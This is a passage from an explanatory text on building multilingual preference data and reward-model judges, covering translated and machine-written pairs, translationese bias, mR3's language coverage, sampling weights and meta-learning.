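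The range of answers limits what even a carefully chosen panel of labellers can teach a model. PRISM, a dataset from 2024, has demographically balanced labellers and conversations about values. But when Zhang and colleagues tried four ways of steering models with it, all four had little success in moving the models towards any of the values in the survey, because the answers in PRISM were too similar. A team that pays Hindi speakers to compare two secular answers will likewise learn little about whether they would prefer a religious one.

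### Telling values from labelling errors

Labels from two language communities can differ for reasons other than the communities' values. In HelpSteer3-Preference, labellers of English pairs often called one answer clearly better, while labellers of pairs in other languages usually called one answer only slightly better. Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies managing the two groups may have trained them differently, or that the non-English prompts were easier.

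Such differences can carry over to reward models. Wang and colleagues trained one scalar reward model on the English pairs and another on the non-English ones, then tested both in English. When both answers were short, each model ranked about 85% of pairs correctly. When the worse answer was long, accuracy fell to 59.8% for the English-trained model but only to 78.3% for the other. The two sets of pairs also differ in their prompts and in the companies that managed the labellers, so the gap is not enough to conclude that English speakers like long answers more.

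Filtering can hide real differences of opinion among labellers. If Brazilian labellers split evenly over a religious answer, the rules for HelpSteer3-Preference may discard the pair as too subjective, and a majority vote would ignore the losing side. Gureja and colleagues may have lost similar information when they settled disagreements with native speakers over safety answers.

More labels per pair make it easier to tell a mistake from a real disagreement. If labellers all share the same preference but each chooses the wrong answer 10% of the time, three labellers would still split two to one on 27% of pairs. With ten labellers, four or more would choose the wrong answer on only about 1% of pairs, so a six-to-four split is unlikely to come from mistakes alone. Zhang and colleagues collected at least ten people's choices for 2,582 prompts in their Community Alignment dataset, which has 233,319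 comparisons from the same five countries.

A close split among labellers could also mean that the answers are equally good. If the split reflects values, the same people should take the same side on related prompts, and both sides should agree on questions with a clear right answer, such as a sum or a point of grammar. A team can mix a few of these questions in with the value-laden ones to identify careless labellers without excluding those who hold a minority view.

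## Translated and machine-written preference data

Many teams can't afford ten labels per pair, or can't find enough speakers of the language to provide them. They can instead machine-translate English preference pairs or have a language model write prompts and answers in the target language. Both methods are cheap, but they fail in different ways.

### One English pair in translation

Here is an English pair about grammar. The prompt is "Correct this sentence: There is less people here today", and the answers are:

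- *There are fewer people here today.* (preferred)
- *There are less people here today.* (rejected)

Spanish uses *menos* for both "fewer" and "less", and *hay* for both "there is" and "there are". Translation software can therefore turn both answers to an English grammar-correction prompt into *Hoy hay menos gente aquí*, so the preferred answer is no longer better. The prompt stops making sense too, because the sentence to correct also becomes *Hoy hay menos gente aquí*, which has no error.

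Identical answers do little harm. A reward model gives them the same score, so the loss stays at 0.69 and the model learns nothing from the pair. Nearly identical answers are worse because the model does learn from them. If the software happens to put *hoy* first in one answer and last in the other, the reward gap starts near zero and 1 − P, which sets the strength of the correction, is about 0.5. The model then learns an arbitrary preference for one word order.

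Translation can also remove flaws from the rejected answer, such as a clumsy sentence or a contradiction. When Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) built a test set for judge models in six languages for *Cross-Lingual Auto Evaluation for Assessing Multilingual LLMs*, they told the people correcting the translations to keep the errors in low-scored answers. They couldn't do this for their 100,000 training examples per language, so experts checked a sample of 100 in each language and found fewer than 5% invalid. However, the experts checked only whether a translation kept the meaning without major errors, and a translation can pass that check even if the answer no longer deserves its original score.

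A third problem affects both answers equally. Suppose both end with "I hope this helps!" and the software translates it as *Espero que esto ayude*. This is grammatical but follows the English closely, where a Spanish speaker might write *Espero que te sirva*. Such traces of the source language are called translationese. Because both answers contain them, the reward model can't learn from the pair that they make an answer worse.

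Some translations are also too long. The Llama models' tokenizer splits Telugu into many small pieces, and Doddapaneni and colleagues found that about 20% of their Telugu examples exceeded the limit of 4,096 tokens. Cutting off the end of an answer during training may remove the mistake that explains its label.

### More languages, the same prompts

Suppose a team translates 10,000 English preference pairs into 22 languages. It then has 230,000 pairs, but only 10,000 different prompts and 20,000 different answers. The dataset includes a question about American tax forms in all 23 languages, but no question about how to address an elderly neighbour in Telugu.

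The team also copies its labelling errors when it translates the pairs. If 500 of the English labels are wrong, 11,500 of the 230,000 pairs have wrong labels. Independent errors would partly cancel out, but these train the reward model on the same 500 mistakes in every language.

Translated copies of English preference data can help a reward model apply what it has learned in English to text in other languages. They help less if the model already does this well.

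### Translated answers against direct ones

Dang and colleagues looked for a way to use translation without teaching a policy to write translationese. An earlier project, Okapi, had trained models in 26 languages on preferences built from translated data, and multilingual models with no preference training later outperformed them. Dang and colleagues suspected that the translations were to blame, although Okapi's base models were also older. They built their own pairs as follows:

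1. Translate about 50,000 English prompts from ShareGPT into 22 languages with NLLB 3.3B.
2. Have Command, a model that is proficient mainly in English, answer each prompt in English, then translate its answer.
3. Have Command R+, a model trained for multilingual use, answer the same prompt directly in the target language.
4. Have a reward model from the company Cohere choose the better answer.

The reward model ranked the translated answer lower 91% of the time. In these pairs, unlike in fully translated ones, signs of translation appear mostly in the rejected answers, so training can steer the policy away from them.

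The researchers trained Aya 23 8B, a chat model for 23 languages, with DPO on the pairs and, separately, with RLOO, a reinforcement learning method. In RLOO, the model writes two new answers to each prompt and learns from the difference between their scores. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each trained model's answers with the original model's. The table gives averages over the 23 languages, and the remaining comparisons were ties.

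| Training data | DPO, wins | DPO, losses | RLOO, wins | RLOO, losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, 50,000 prompts | 43.3% | 40.6% | 46.4% | 38.9% |
| 5 languages, 50,000 prompts | 43.8% | 39.1% | 54.4% | 35.8% |
| 23 languages, 50,000 prompts | 47.0% | 37.1% | 54.0% | 38.0% |
| 23 languages, 230,000 prompts | 50.2% | 39.0% | 53.4% | 37.0% |

The best model also won 70.7% of comparisons on a summarisation test. But the RLOO results aren't evidence for the design of the pairs, because RLOO uses only the prompts and the reward model, not the paired answers.

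In the DPO runs with 50,000 prompts, wins exceeded losses by 2.7 points after training on English and by 9.9 points after training on all 23 languages. The pairs in other languages evidently helped. But Dang and colleagues had no run in which both answers were translations, or in which neither was, so a different kind of pair might have helped just as much.

Command was also the weaker model in most languages, so DPO may have trained the policy to write more like Command R+ in general. Win rates don't show whether the policy's answers sounded less translated. The prompts were still machine translations of ShareGPT users' English prompts.

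Some later methods, such as the 2025 work on implicit rewards, keep the translated prompts but have the policy write every answer directly in the target language.

### Judges that prefer translated text

Pairs like these steer a policy away from translationese only if the labeller ranks translated text lower, and some models do the opposite. For *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, researchers took human-written texts from Belebele, a reading test, and made a second version of each by translating it into another language and back. GPT-4o then chose between the two versions of 200 texts in each of 30 languages. It saw every pair in both orders, and the researchers measured

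bias = pairs where it chose the machine version both times / pairs where it made the same choice both times

If GPT-4o was consistent on 150 pairs and chose the machine version in 90 of them, the bias would be 0.6. The measured bias was small in high-resource languages and much larger in low-resource ones. But Belebele's texts are human translations from English, so the experiment doesn't show how GPT-4o treats text originally written in the language.

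The researchers found two features that went with the bias. GPT-4o was more likely to choose the machine version when a model's internal representation of it was closer to that of English text. It was also more likely to choose it when the text was easy to predict from its English translation. They measured this second feature as

surprise = −(1/T) × sum of log P(token | English version, earlier tokens)

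where T is the number of tokens. Machine translations tend to be less surprising because they follow the English. These are correlations, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't trace the bias to particular training data.

Models can prefer machine translations to human ones even in Swedish, which has plenty of text. *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (2026) compared the probabilities that models gave to a human and a machine translation of the same sentence. Most models favoured the machine version in most cases, even in a set where its translated wording was obvious. The largest model, Gemma 12B, did best on that set, favouring the human version 58% of the time.

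A labeller with this bias would undermine Dang and colleagues' method, because it would mark the translated answer as preferred and DPO would then train the policy to write more translationese. The reward model they used apparently didn't have this problem, but they tested no language below class 3 of the Joshi scheme, and GPT-4o's bias was strongest in low-resource languages.

*Mitigating Translationese Bias* proposes a remedy called DIBJudge. During training, the judge processes each input through two branches, and only one of them feeds the verdict. The loss is

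total = verdict loss + β × compression + γ × bias loss + λ × overlap

The compression term limits how much information about the input reaches the verdict. The bias loss trains the other branch to capture predictability and closeness to English, and the overlap term penalises correlation between the two branches. Together they should keep the verdict from depending on those two features. The researchers report that DIBJudge substantially reduces the bias.

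### How a model wrote M-Prometheus's training data

A team can also do without translation. Pombal and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write most of the non-English training data for their M-Prometheus judges, because it wrote more fluently in other languages than GPT-4 or GPT-4o in early trials. They worked in French, Portuguese, Greek, Chinese and Hindi:

1. Start from 1,000 English rubrics, each of which describes one quality of an answer and what deserves a score from 1 to 5. These come from the English data behind an earlier judge, Prometheus.
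2. Have Claude write five instructions for each rubric in each language.
3. For each instruction, have Claude write five answers that deserve scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, with an explanation of each score in English. For half the instructions, it also writes a model answer for the judge to compare against.
4. Pair the answer that scores 5 with each of the other four, and the one that scores 4 with the one that scores 2. This gives five pairs per instruction, and the answer with the higher score counts as preferred.
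5. Have Claude write an English explanation of why the preferred answer in each pair is better.

The finished data contain 10,000 scored answers and 10,000 pairs in each language. The researchers also had Claude write 16,000 texts and five translations of each, again with scores from 1 to 5. This produced 80,000 rated translations for eight language pairs, such as English to Czech and English to Hindi.

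In the first version of the paper, from April 2025, Pombal and colleagues call their data "natively multilingual", meaning that it was not translated. Native speakers did not write it either, so the term in the October 2025 abstract, "synthetic multilingual feedback data", is clearer.

Each label records the score Claude was aiming for, so the label is wrong if Claude tries to write an answer worth 3 and produces one worth 5. The deliberate flaws also follow the rubric, so a pair may test little knowledge of the language. In one Portuguese example, two answers explain how to set up a waste management system. The rubric scores organisation, and the preferred answer has numbered sections while the rejected one is a single block of text. A judge could choose correctly without reading much Portuguese. Since Claude wrote both answers, any foreign-sounding habits it has in Portuguese are probably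 in both.

### Comparing the training data

Pombal and colleagues tested whether such data are better than translations. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the English data of Prometheus 2, then repeated the training with different data added. For the translated version, they used Tower-v2 to translate the English data into French, Portuguese and Chinese.

| Added to the English data | MM-Eval | M-RewardBench | RewardBench (English) | Literary translation | Best-of-30 win rate |
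|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.646 | 0.782 | 0.777 | 0.284 | 61.4% |
| Translated, 3 languages | 0.628 | 0.782 | 0.777 | 0.222 | 66.5% |
| Machine-written, 3 languages | 0.648 | 0.769 | 0.786 | 0.316 | 68.7% |
| Machine-written, 5 languages | 0.662 | 0.776 | 0.788 | 0.337 | 66.1% |
| Translation rating | 0.675 | 0.780 | 0.778 | 0.422 | 59.7% |

The first three columns of results are accuracies. The fourth is the rank correlation between the judge's ranking of translated book excerpts and a human ranking.

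The last column comes from the test used to compare base models, in which a judge picks from a small model's 30 answers to each of 500 prompts. The judge scored each answer separately, and the researchers broke ties at random. Llama 3.3 70B then compared the chosen answers and the small model's usual ones with reference answers, which gave the expected win rate. A judge that chose at random would get about 50%. A judge that gives top marks to most of the 30 answers is also choosing largely at random, even if its scores are reasonable.

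Pombal and colleagues conclude that machine-written data are more effective than translated data everywhere except on M-RewardBench. The figures for the two versions with three languages are consistent with this, but the evidence is weaker than the conclusion suggests.

Some differences are tiny. On MM-Eval, training on machine-written data in three languages beat English-only training by 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. The versions score nearly the same on M-RewardBench, where translated data lead by less than 0.1 points.

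Translated data also did well on the best-of-30 test, the one closest to how people use a reward model. It raised the win rate by 5.1 points over English-only training, while machine-written data in the same three languages raised it by 7.3 points. Machine-written data in five languages did slightly worse than translated data in three languages, even though the two added languages included Hindi, which is in the test. The translation-rating data gave the best MM-Eval score and the worst best-of-30 result. Most of its gain on MM-Eval came from a subset that tests whether the judge can detect answers that mix languages.

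The advantage on MM-Eval isn't consistent either. In German, which neither training set includes, the judge trained on translated data matched the one trained on three languages of machine-written data in Chat and scored 8 points higher in Linguistics and 5 higher in Reasoning. In English, the judge trained on translated data scored higher in all three categories but 12 points lower in Safety.

A larger problem is that the two kinds of data differ in more than translation. GPT-4 wrote the original English examples that Tower-v2 translated, whereas Claude wrote the others, so any difference in results may reflect which model writes better. The translated examples also repeat prompts and answers that were already in the English training data, while Claude's examples were new. A fairer experiment would compare examples Claude wrote directly in French, Portuguese and Chinese with translations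 of new examples it wrote in English.

### Why Hercule did well with translated data

Doddapaneni and colleagues had reported success with translated data a few months earlier. They trained Hercule, a set of judges based on Llama 3.1 8B, one for each of six languages. GPT-4o translated the prompts and answers in the training data, while the rubrics, model answers and explanations stayed in English. Hercule scores one answer at a time from 1 to 5, and the table shows the agreement between its scores and the reference scores, measured by weighted kappa.

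| Judge | Bengali | German | French | Hindi | Telugu | Urdu | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no extra training | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Llama, trained in English | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Llama, trained in German | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Hercule, trained in the test language | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

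Pombal and colleagues suspect that translated training data worked here because the test was translated too. In both the training and test data, OpenAI's models wrote answers meant to earn set scores and GPT-4o translated them, although people corrected the test translations.

But this explanation doesn't fit their results very well, because M-RewardBench is also a translated test, and translated training data brought almost no gain on it.

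The scores in the table suggest another reason. The English-trained judge scored only 0.08 in Hindi, and training on translated German raised this to 0.70. Since German examples can't have taught it much Hindi, they may have taught it to apply an English rubric to an answer in another language, which it had never had to do in training. German training accounts for 0.19 of the average gain of 0.23 over English training, and training in the test language adds the other 0.04. Qwen2.5 had less to gain because it judged other languages reasonably well after English training. Hercule was also trained on more data, with 100,000 examples per language.

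Doddapaneni and colleagues also ran a smaller test of Hercule on answers that language models wrote in the target languages, which Pombal and colleagues overlook when they describe it as tested only on translated data. Three models answered 100 prompts in each of four languages, and native speakers scored the answers. Hercule's scores correlated better with the native speakers' scores than GPT-4o's did in Telugu (0.74 against 0.62), Urdu (0.78 against 0.67) and Bengali (0.42 against 0.37), but not in Hindi (0.53 against 0.61). The prompts were still human translations from English, and the test didn't include the English-trained judge.

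In tests by Pombal and colleagues, Hercule chose the right answer in only 49% of MM-Eval's pairs, perhaps because it wasn't trained to compare two answers. On the best-of-30 test, though, it scored 64.9%, compared with 66.4% for M-Prometheus 7B and 55.9% for Qwen2.5 7B, which wasn't trained as a judge.

### Languages that the model knows poorly

These experiments provide very little evidence about low-resource languages. Greek, in class 3, is the least-resourced of the five languages in M-Prometheus's machine-written data. There seems to be no study that compares a reward model trained on machine-written pairs in a language from classes 0 to 2 with one trained on native-speaker data.

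The nearest evidence comes from simpler tasks, such as sentiment classification. *A Rigorous Evaluation of LLM Data Generation Strategies for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) compared classifiers trained on labelled examples written by language models with classifiers trained on the original human data. With the best generation method for each language, the classifiers trained on machine-written data did 3.1% worse in German, 5.8% worse in English and 11.5% worse in Welsh. The gap is larger in English than in German, so the amount of text in a language isn't the only factor, but the Welsh result is what one would expect if the models write Welsh less well.

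Preference data are probably more sensitive to bad writing than sentiment data. A film review in broken Welsh can still be recognisably negative, so its sentiment label is right and a classifier can learn from it. A preference label, however, depends on the quality of the answer. If Claude wrote five answers in Bodo, the one meant to score 5 might be the most complete and still be full of grammatical errors. A reward model could learn from pairs of such answers to prefer complete ones, which it could also learn from English data. It couldn't learn to prefer well-written Bodo, because none of the answers would be well written.

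Translation may then be the better choice for some languages, because a translation system with dedicated training data for a language can write it better than a general chat model. In that case, Dang and colleagues' method goes wrong even with a perfect labeller, since the translated answer is the better one and the policy learns to imitate it. Where neither system writes the language well, as in Inuktitut, more pairs from either won't help.

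A team can find out which case it is in with a small sample. Native speakers can pick the better answer in each of 100 translated pairs and 100 machine-written pairs without seeing the labels, and say whether either answer sounds like a person wrote it. If they agree with 80% of the labels in one set, the true agreement rate for that set is probably between about 72% and 88%. This range is too wide to separate two methods of similar quality, but narrow enough to identify a set whose labels are little better than guesses.

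## How many languages to cover and how much data each gets

A team that wants one reward model for many languages has to divide its data among them. Developers usually describe the result by its number of languages, but "coverage" or "diversity" can mean any of four things:

- the number of languages with at least one example
- the number of examples in each language
- the spread over language families and scripts
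- the variety of tasks and answers within each language

A dataset can do well on one measure of coverage and badly on the rest. For example, translated pairs can give every language plenty of data but add no new prompts. MENLO has prompts for 47 language varieties, but only about 137 pairs in each. The machine-written data for M-Prometheus use four scripts, but four of their five languages (French, Portuguese, Greek and Hindi) are Indo-European. *Challenges and Recommendations* warns that a study can include many languages but pay little attention to low-resource ones.

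### From 3 million examples to 100,000

By number of languages, *mR3* claims the broadest coverage of any reward model, with 72 in its training data. The data behind Nemotron Multilingual have 13. The researchers built their dataset as follows:

1. Collect over 3 million examples in 125 languages from six public sources. Two contain human preferences: the Chatbot Arena votes and HelpSteer3-Preference. The others contain general-knowledge questions, maths, code, and text to classify as safe or unsafe.
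2. Have GPT-4.1 write a rubric for examples that lack one.
3. Have a teacher model, GPT-OSS-120B, judge each example in the three language settings described earlier. Keep the example only if the teacher's verdict matches the label in all three.
4. Have a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, judge each example five times, and remove those it gets right every time. This leaves 441,199 examples.
5. Keep everything that remains from the four smaller sources. From the knowledge and safety sources, keep the examples that GPT-OSS-20B got right at most twice, then fill up to 100,000 by sampling from the rest, favouring the harder ones.
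6. Sort the examples from easy to hard and train the judge to reproduce the teacher's reasoning and verdicts.

Difficulty determines which examples stay in the dataset. No step sets a minimum or maximum for any language.

### What the 72 languages contain

The table groups the final dataset by the resource classes of Joshi and colleagues. Its last column counts only examples from the two sources of human preferences.

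| Class | Languages | Examples | Human preference pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 14 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 23 | 4,766 | 273 |
| 4 | 18 | 33,998 | 5,496 |
| 5 | 8 | 61,150 | 30,542 |
| Unclassified (Klingon) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

These published counts add up to 71 languages and 99,948 examples, slightly below the stated totals.

The 21 languages in classes 0 to 2 have 33 examples between them, and most have just one or two. Each example is one website visitor's vote, and a judge can't learn what makes a good answer in a language from a single vote. Removing all 33 examples would cut the number of languages by more than a quarter but the amount of data by only 0.03%.

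Class 3 has more data, but 4,338 of its 4,766 examples come from two of the six sources, the safety source and the knowledge source, which each cover a single class 3 language. The other sources supply the remaining 428.

Task variety is also uneven. Just over half of the dataset is safety examples, while the languages in classes 0 to 2 have only Chatbot Arena votes. Class 5 has 84% of the human preference pairs, compared with 61% of all examples. The large safety source makes the dataset look more balanced than it is for a team that wants to know which of two helpful answers people prefer.

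### Whether the filters remove languages

The filters in steps 3 and 4 probably account for the drop from 125 languages to 72. The rarest languages appear only in the Chatbot Arena votes, and step 5 kept every vote that passed both filters. Of the 120,339 votes, 20,440 (17%) remained.

Many languages would have disappeared even if the filters treated all languages alike. If each example had a 17% chance of passing the filters, a language with one example would have a 17% chance of staying in the dataset, and a language with five would have a 61% chance. The loss of 53 languages therefore doesn't show that the teacher judged them poorly.

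But the teacher's weaknesses could well have made the loss worse. When GPT-OSS-120B reasoned in the language of the question, it correctly answered 73.8% of INCLUDE's regional-knowledge questions in high-resource languages and 64.3% in low-resource ones, but only 45.2% in Basque. An example has to pass in all three settings, so fewer than half of examples as hard as INCLUDE's questions would pass in Basque.

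Removing easy examples should have the opposite effect. GPT-OSS-20B is less likely to be right five times out of five in a language it knows poorly, so this filter should remove fewer of that language's examples. *mR3* does not report pass rates by language, so it is unclear which effect is larger.

The filters may also change which kinds of examples remain. If the teacher is weak in Basque, it is most likely to get a pair right when comparing the answers takes little Basque, such as when one answer ignores the question. It would tend to get pairs wrong when they depend on a verb ending or a local custom, and the filter would then discard them.

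Dropping the teacher filter could harm the judge, because it learns to imitate the teacher's reasoning. Training with GPT-OSS-20B as the teacher lowered the 4-billion-parameter judge's score on INCLUDE from 61.5% to 54.2%, while training with the stronger teacher raised it to 63.0%. A scalar reward model needs only the label, not the teacher's reasoning, so native-speaker pairs that the teacher gets wrong could still be useful for training one.

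### How the mR3 judge compares with others

The table compares the 14-billion-parameter mR3 judge with four others. R3 is an earlier judge from some of the same researchers, trained only on English data. All the models received English instructions and reasoned in English.

| Judge | M-RewardBench | RewardBench (English) | MM-Eval | IndoPref | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, the base model | 88.5% | 89.7% | 84.3% | 73.2% | 83.9% |
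| R3, 14B | 88.1% | 91.0% | 84.0% | 72.7% | 83.9% |
| Nemotron Multilingual, 49B | 89.0% | 89.6% | 76.3% | 68.4% | 80.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, the teacher | 89.1% | 90.3% | 85.0% | 72.2% | 84.1% |
| mR3, 14B | 89.2% | 90.8% | 86.1% | 74.1% | 85.0% |

The mR3 judge has the best average score, but it is only 1.1 points above its base model. The researchers tested their judges after each of three passes through the training data and reported the best results, which could explain the judge's small lead of 0.1 points over its teacher on M-RewardBench.

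*mR3* attributes its gains over R3 to multilingual training data. R3 is slightly better in English and worse on the three other tests, which is consistent with that explanation, but this version of R3 learned from 4,000 examples and mR3 from 100,000. Among the 8-billion-parameter versions, mR3 beat R3 by 2.6 points on M-RewardBench, 4.8 on MM-Eval and 1.7 on the English benchmark, which suggests that the extra data helped in every language. To isolate the effect of the languages, the researchers would need to train a judge on 100,000 English examples chosen in the same way.

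mR3's lead over Nemotron Multilingual is even weaker evidence about the choice of languages. On MM-Eval's reasoning questions, mR3 scored 90% and Nemotron Multilingual scored 38%, well below chance. Across the other four categories, Nemotron Multilingual was about one point ahead on average. Its English-only counterpart did just as badly on the reasoning questions, so the low score is more likely due to the task or the answer format than to the choice of languages.

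Task variety appears to explain the largest gain. On RTP-LX, which tests whether a judge recognises toxic text in 27 languages, Qwen3-14B's F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) rose from 78.4% to 90.2% after training on the mR3 data, half of which are safety examples. Much of this gain may not require multilingual data. The 8-billion-parameter base model scored 78.4%, compared with 87.1% after R3's English training and 90.0% after mR3's training.

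On the knowledge and maths tests, mR3 beat its base model by about a point or less and stayed slightly behind its teacher.

### More examples and a different order

The researchers also trained the 4-billion-parameter judge on smaller amounts of data. The last column of the table averages seven tests. The paper's own table swaps the headings for MM-Eval and IndoPref, an error corrected here.

| Training examples | M-RewardBench | MM-Eval | INCLUDE | Average |
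|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 80.1% | 61.5% | 79.6% |
| 10,000 | 86.1% | 79.3% | 60.2% | 80.5% |
| 25,000 | 86.0% | 79.6% | 60.1% | 80.4% |
| 50,000 | 86.4% | 80.2% | 60.3% | 80.6% |
| 100,000 | 87.6% | 82.6% | 63.0% | 82.1% |

The average hardly changes between 10,000 and 50,000 examples, then rises by 1.5 points at 100,000. The researchers suggest that smaller datasets don't cover 72 languages well enough. I doubt this is the main reason. If they drew the subsets at random, almost all of the extra 50,000 examples would be in well-resourced languages and only about 17 would be in classes 0 to 2, far too few to move these averages.

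The order of the examples mattered less. Sorting them from easy to hard gave an average of 82.1% on the same seven tests, compared with 81.7% for a random order and 81.6% for hard to easy. Putting all the English examples before the others made little difference when the researchers shuffled each group or sorted it from hard to easy, but the average fell to 80.3% when they sorted each group from easy to hard. A team with limited computing power could reasonably shuffle its data instead of sorting it.

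### Languages outside the training data

If one or two examples teach a judge almost nothing about a language, it should do about as well in similar languages with no examples. The results are consistent with this. The *mR3* training data contains no Telugu, Albanian, Malayalam or Nepali. In these four languages, training raised Qwen3-14B's INCLUDE score from 66.4% to 67.9% with English reasoning, and from 49.4% to 64.4% with reasoning in the target language. The second gain, 15 points, is about as large as the 14-point gain across all seven of INCLUDE's low-resource languages.

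But these languages were new only to the judge's training. Qwen3-14B already answered two-thirds of the four-option questions correctly, so it had learned much of all four languages, or at least of what the questions covered, from ordinary text. Where the base model starts out weaker, the judge stays weak too. In Basque, for example, training raised the score only from 40.2% to 47.8%.

INCLUDE also has one correct answer per question, so it doesn't show whether a judge would choose the Telugu answer that Telugu speakers prefer. The human ratings of the judge's reasoning come closer to measuring this, but each of the three unseen languages in that study (Javanese, Albanian and Telugu) had only one rater. The results show that training in some languages can improve a skill the judge then uses in others, but not that it can make up for a base model's poor knowledge of a language.

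### Giving small languages more weight

Instead of taking every example equally often, a team can draw examples from small languages more often than their number would justify. A common rule gives language l a share of the draws equal to

share of l = n_l^α / sum of n_k^α over all languages k

where n_l is the number of examples in language l and α is between 0 and 1. With α at 1, each language's share matches its share of the data. With α at 0, every language gets the same share.

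Take three languages with 60,000, 4,000 and 25 examples. The table shows what happens in 100,000 draws.

| α | Share of the largest | Share of the middle one | Share of the smallest | Times each of the 25 examples recurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.7% | 6.2% | 0.04% | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 78.2% | 20.2% | 1.6% | 64 |
| 0.3 | 64.9% | 28.8% | 6.3% | 251 |
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 1,333 |

An α of 0.3 works reasonably well for the middle language. Each of its 4,000 examples recurs about seven times, and together they now have a real influence on the reward model. For the smallest language, the rule mostly repeats examples the model has already memorised.

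The Bradley-Terry loss scales each correction by 1 − P, where P is the probability the model assigns to the labelled preference. Once the model has memorised a pair and its reward gap has reached 5, 1 − P is only 0.007, so later repeats change almost nothing. By then, the model may have learned to reward whatever words happen to be common in the 25 preferred answers. One careless label among the 25 would also recur 251 times.

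Reweighting can correct an imbalance between languages that each have thousands of pairs, but it can't replace missing data. It would do little for the 21 smallest languages in the mR3 dataset, because a higher weight would only show the judge the same one or two votes per language more often.

### One language or three

*mR3* has no experiment that varies the number of languages. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri, 2026) compares judges trained on English, Spanish or Basque alone with judges trained on all three. Basque is a useful test because it has no known relatives, so a judge can't benefit from training data in a related language.

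The data started as 100,000 English examples from the training set of the first Prometheus judge. Each contains a prompt, an answer, a rubric, a reference answer and a score from 1 to 5 with an explanation. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model translated the examples into Spanish, and Latxa, a version of Llama adapted to Basque, translated them into Basque. The rubrics stayed in English because judges trained with English rubrics correlated better with the reference scores (0.73) than judges trained with translated ones (0.56).

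The researchers trained three 8-billion-parameter base models on each version of the data and tested them on RECON, a set of 500 examples made in much the same way as the training data, with translations corrected by professionals. The table gives the average correlation between the judges' scores and the reference scores.

| Training data | English test | Spanish test | Basque test |
|---|---|---|---|
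| None | 0.602 | 0.468 | 0.567 |
| English | 0.840 | 0.663 | 0.636 |
| Spanish | 0.767 | 0.771 | 0.671 |
| Basque | 0.755 | 0.757 | 0.724 |
| All three | 0.793 | 0.785 | 0.766 |

Training on Basque, Spanish and English together, rather than on the test language alone, improved the correlation by 0.042 in Basque and 0.014 in Spanish but lowered it by 0.047 in English. Zubiaga and colleagues take this as a sign that learning transfers mostly from languages with more resources to those with fewer.

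However, the combined dataset was three times as large, so the judges also trained for three times as many steps. The extra training can't explain all the results, since English got worse even though the combined set contains every English example. But it could explain some or all of the gain in Basque. A fairer comparison would use a third of the examples from each language, for a total of 100,000.

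The numbers may also be imprecise. The paper gives two English results for what appears to be the same fine-tuned 70-billion-parameter judge, 0.831 in one table and 0.900 in another. This difference is larger than the gain in Basque.

The judge trained only on Basque did almost as well in Spanish as the judge trained on Spanish, and it had the best average over the three tests of any judge trained on a single language. Similarity between related languages can't explain this. As with Doddapaneni and colleagues' judges trained on German, the training may mainly have taught the judges to apply an English rubric to an answer in another language, which they could learn from data in any language other than English.

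Three of Dang and colleagues' experiments with policies used 50,000 prompts each, so differences between these runs don't come from the number of prompts. Adding languages to English helped with both DPO and RLOO, but going from five languages to 23 helped only with DPO. For judges, going from three to five languages in M-Prometheus's machine-written data also had mixed results, and this change added examples as well as languages.

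### The base model and the tasks

Adding a language to the judge's training data matters less if the base model already handles that language well. Zubiaga and colleagues compared two ways to get a Basque judge with 8 billion parameters. Latxa's correlation on the Basque test was 0.745 before judge training and rose only to 0.760 after training on English examples. Ordinary Llama rose from 0.388 to 0.717 after training on Basque examples, but still scored lower than Latxa.

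Training in three languages also didn't make up for a narrow range of tasks. The researchers tested Latxa on FLASK, a set of 2,000 examples in which people scored answers that language models had written without aiming for a particular score. After the multilingual training, the correlation between the 70-billion-parameter version's scores and the human scores fell from 0.594 to 0.440 in English and from 0.424 to 0.336 in Basque. The model began giving the top score too often and got worse at judging logic and factual accuracy.

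The smaller judges improved on FLASK after fine-tuning but still scored lower than the large judge did without it. In Basque, for example, the 8-billion-parameter judge rose from 0.213 to 0.308. A team that can run a large model should therefore test it as is before fine-tuning it on a single type of example, even if the examples cover many languages.

### Learning a starting point from other languages

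Ordinary multilingual training looks for one set of weights that does well in all the training languages at once. Meta-learning instead looks for weights that a few examples can quickly adapt to a new language. Lin and colleagues apply a method called MAML, short for model-agnostic meta-learning, to scalar reward models:

1. Pick a batch of languages that have plenty of preference pairs.
2. For each language, copy the reward model and adjust the copy with one gradient step on some of that language's pairs.
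3. Measure the adjusted copy's Bradley-Terry loss on other pairs from the same language.
4. Average the gradients of these losses across the languages and use the result to update the original model.
5. Repeat many times, then train the resulting model on the few pairs in the target language.

If φ stands for the reward model's weights and L for the loss in a language, the copy's weights and the update are

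φ_copy = φ − α × gradient of L(φ)

φ_new = φ − η × average gradient of L(φ_copy)

where α and η are step sizes (this α has nothing to do with the one in the sampling rule). Lin and colleagues also apply the method to DPO, where it finds a starting point for the policy instead of the reward model.

A model with a single weight w shows how this differs from ordinary training. Suppose the loss is w²/2 in language A, where the best weight is 0, and 2(w − 1)² in language B, where the best weight is 1. Ordinary training minimises the sum of the two losses, which gives a weight of 0.8. One gradient step with a step size of 0.2 then moves the weight to 0.96 in B but only to 0.64 in A. The starting point that gives the lowest total loss after one step is 0.2, which is nearer the best weight for A because the model learns B faster. One step from there leads to 0.84 in B and 0.16 in A, equally close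 to the best weight in each.

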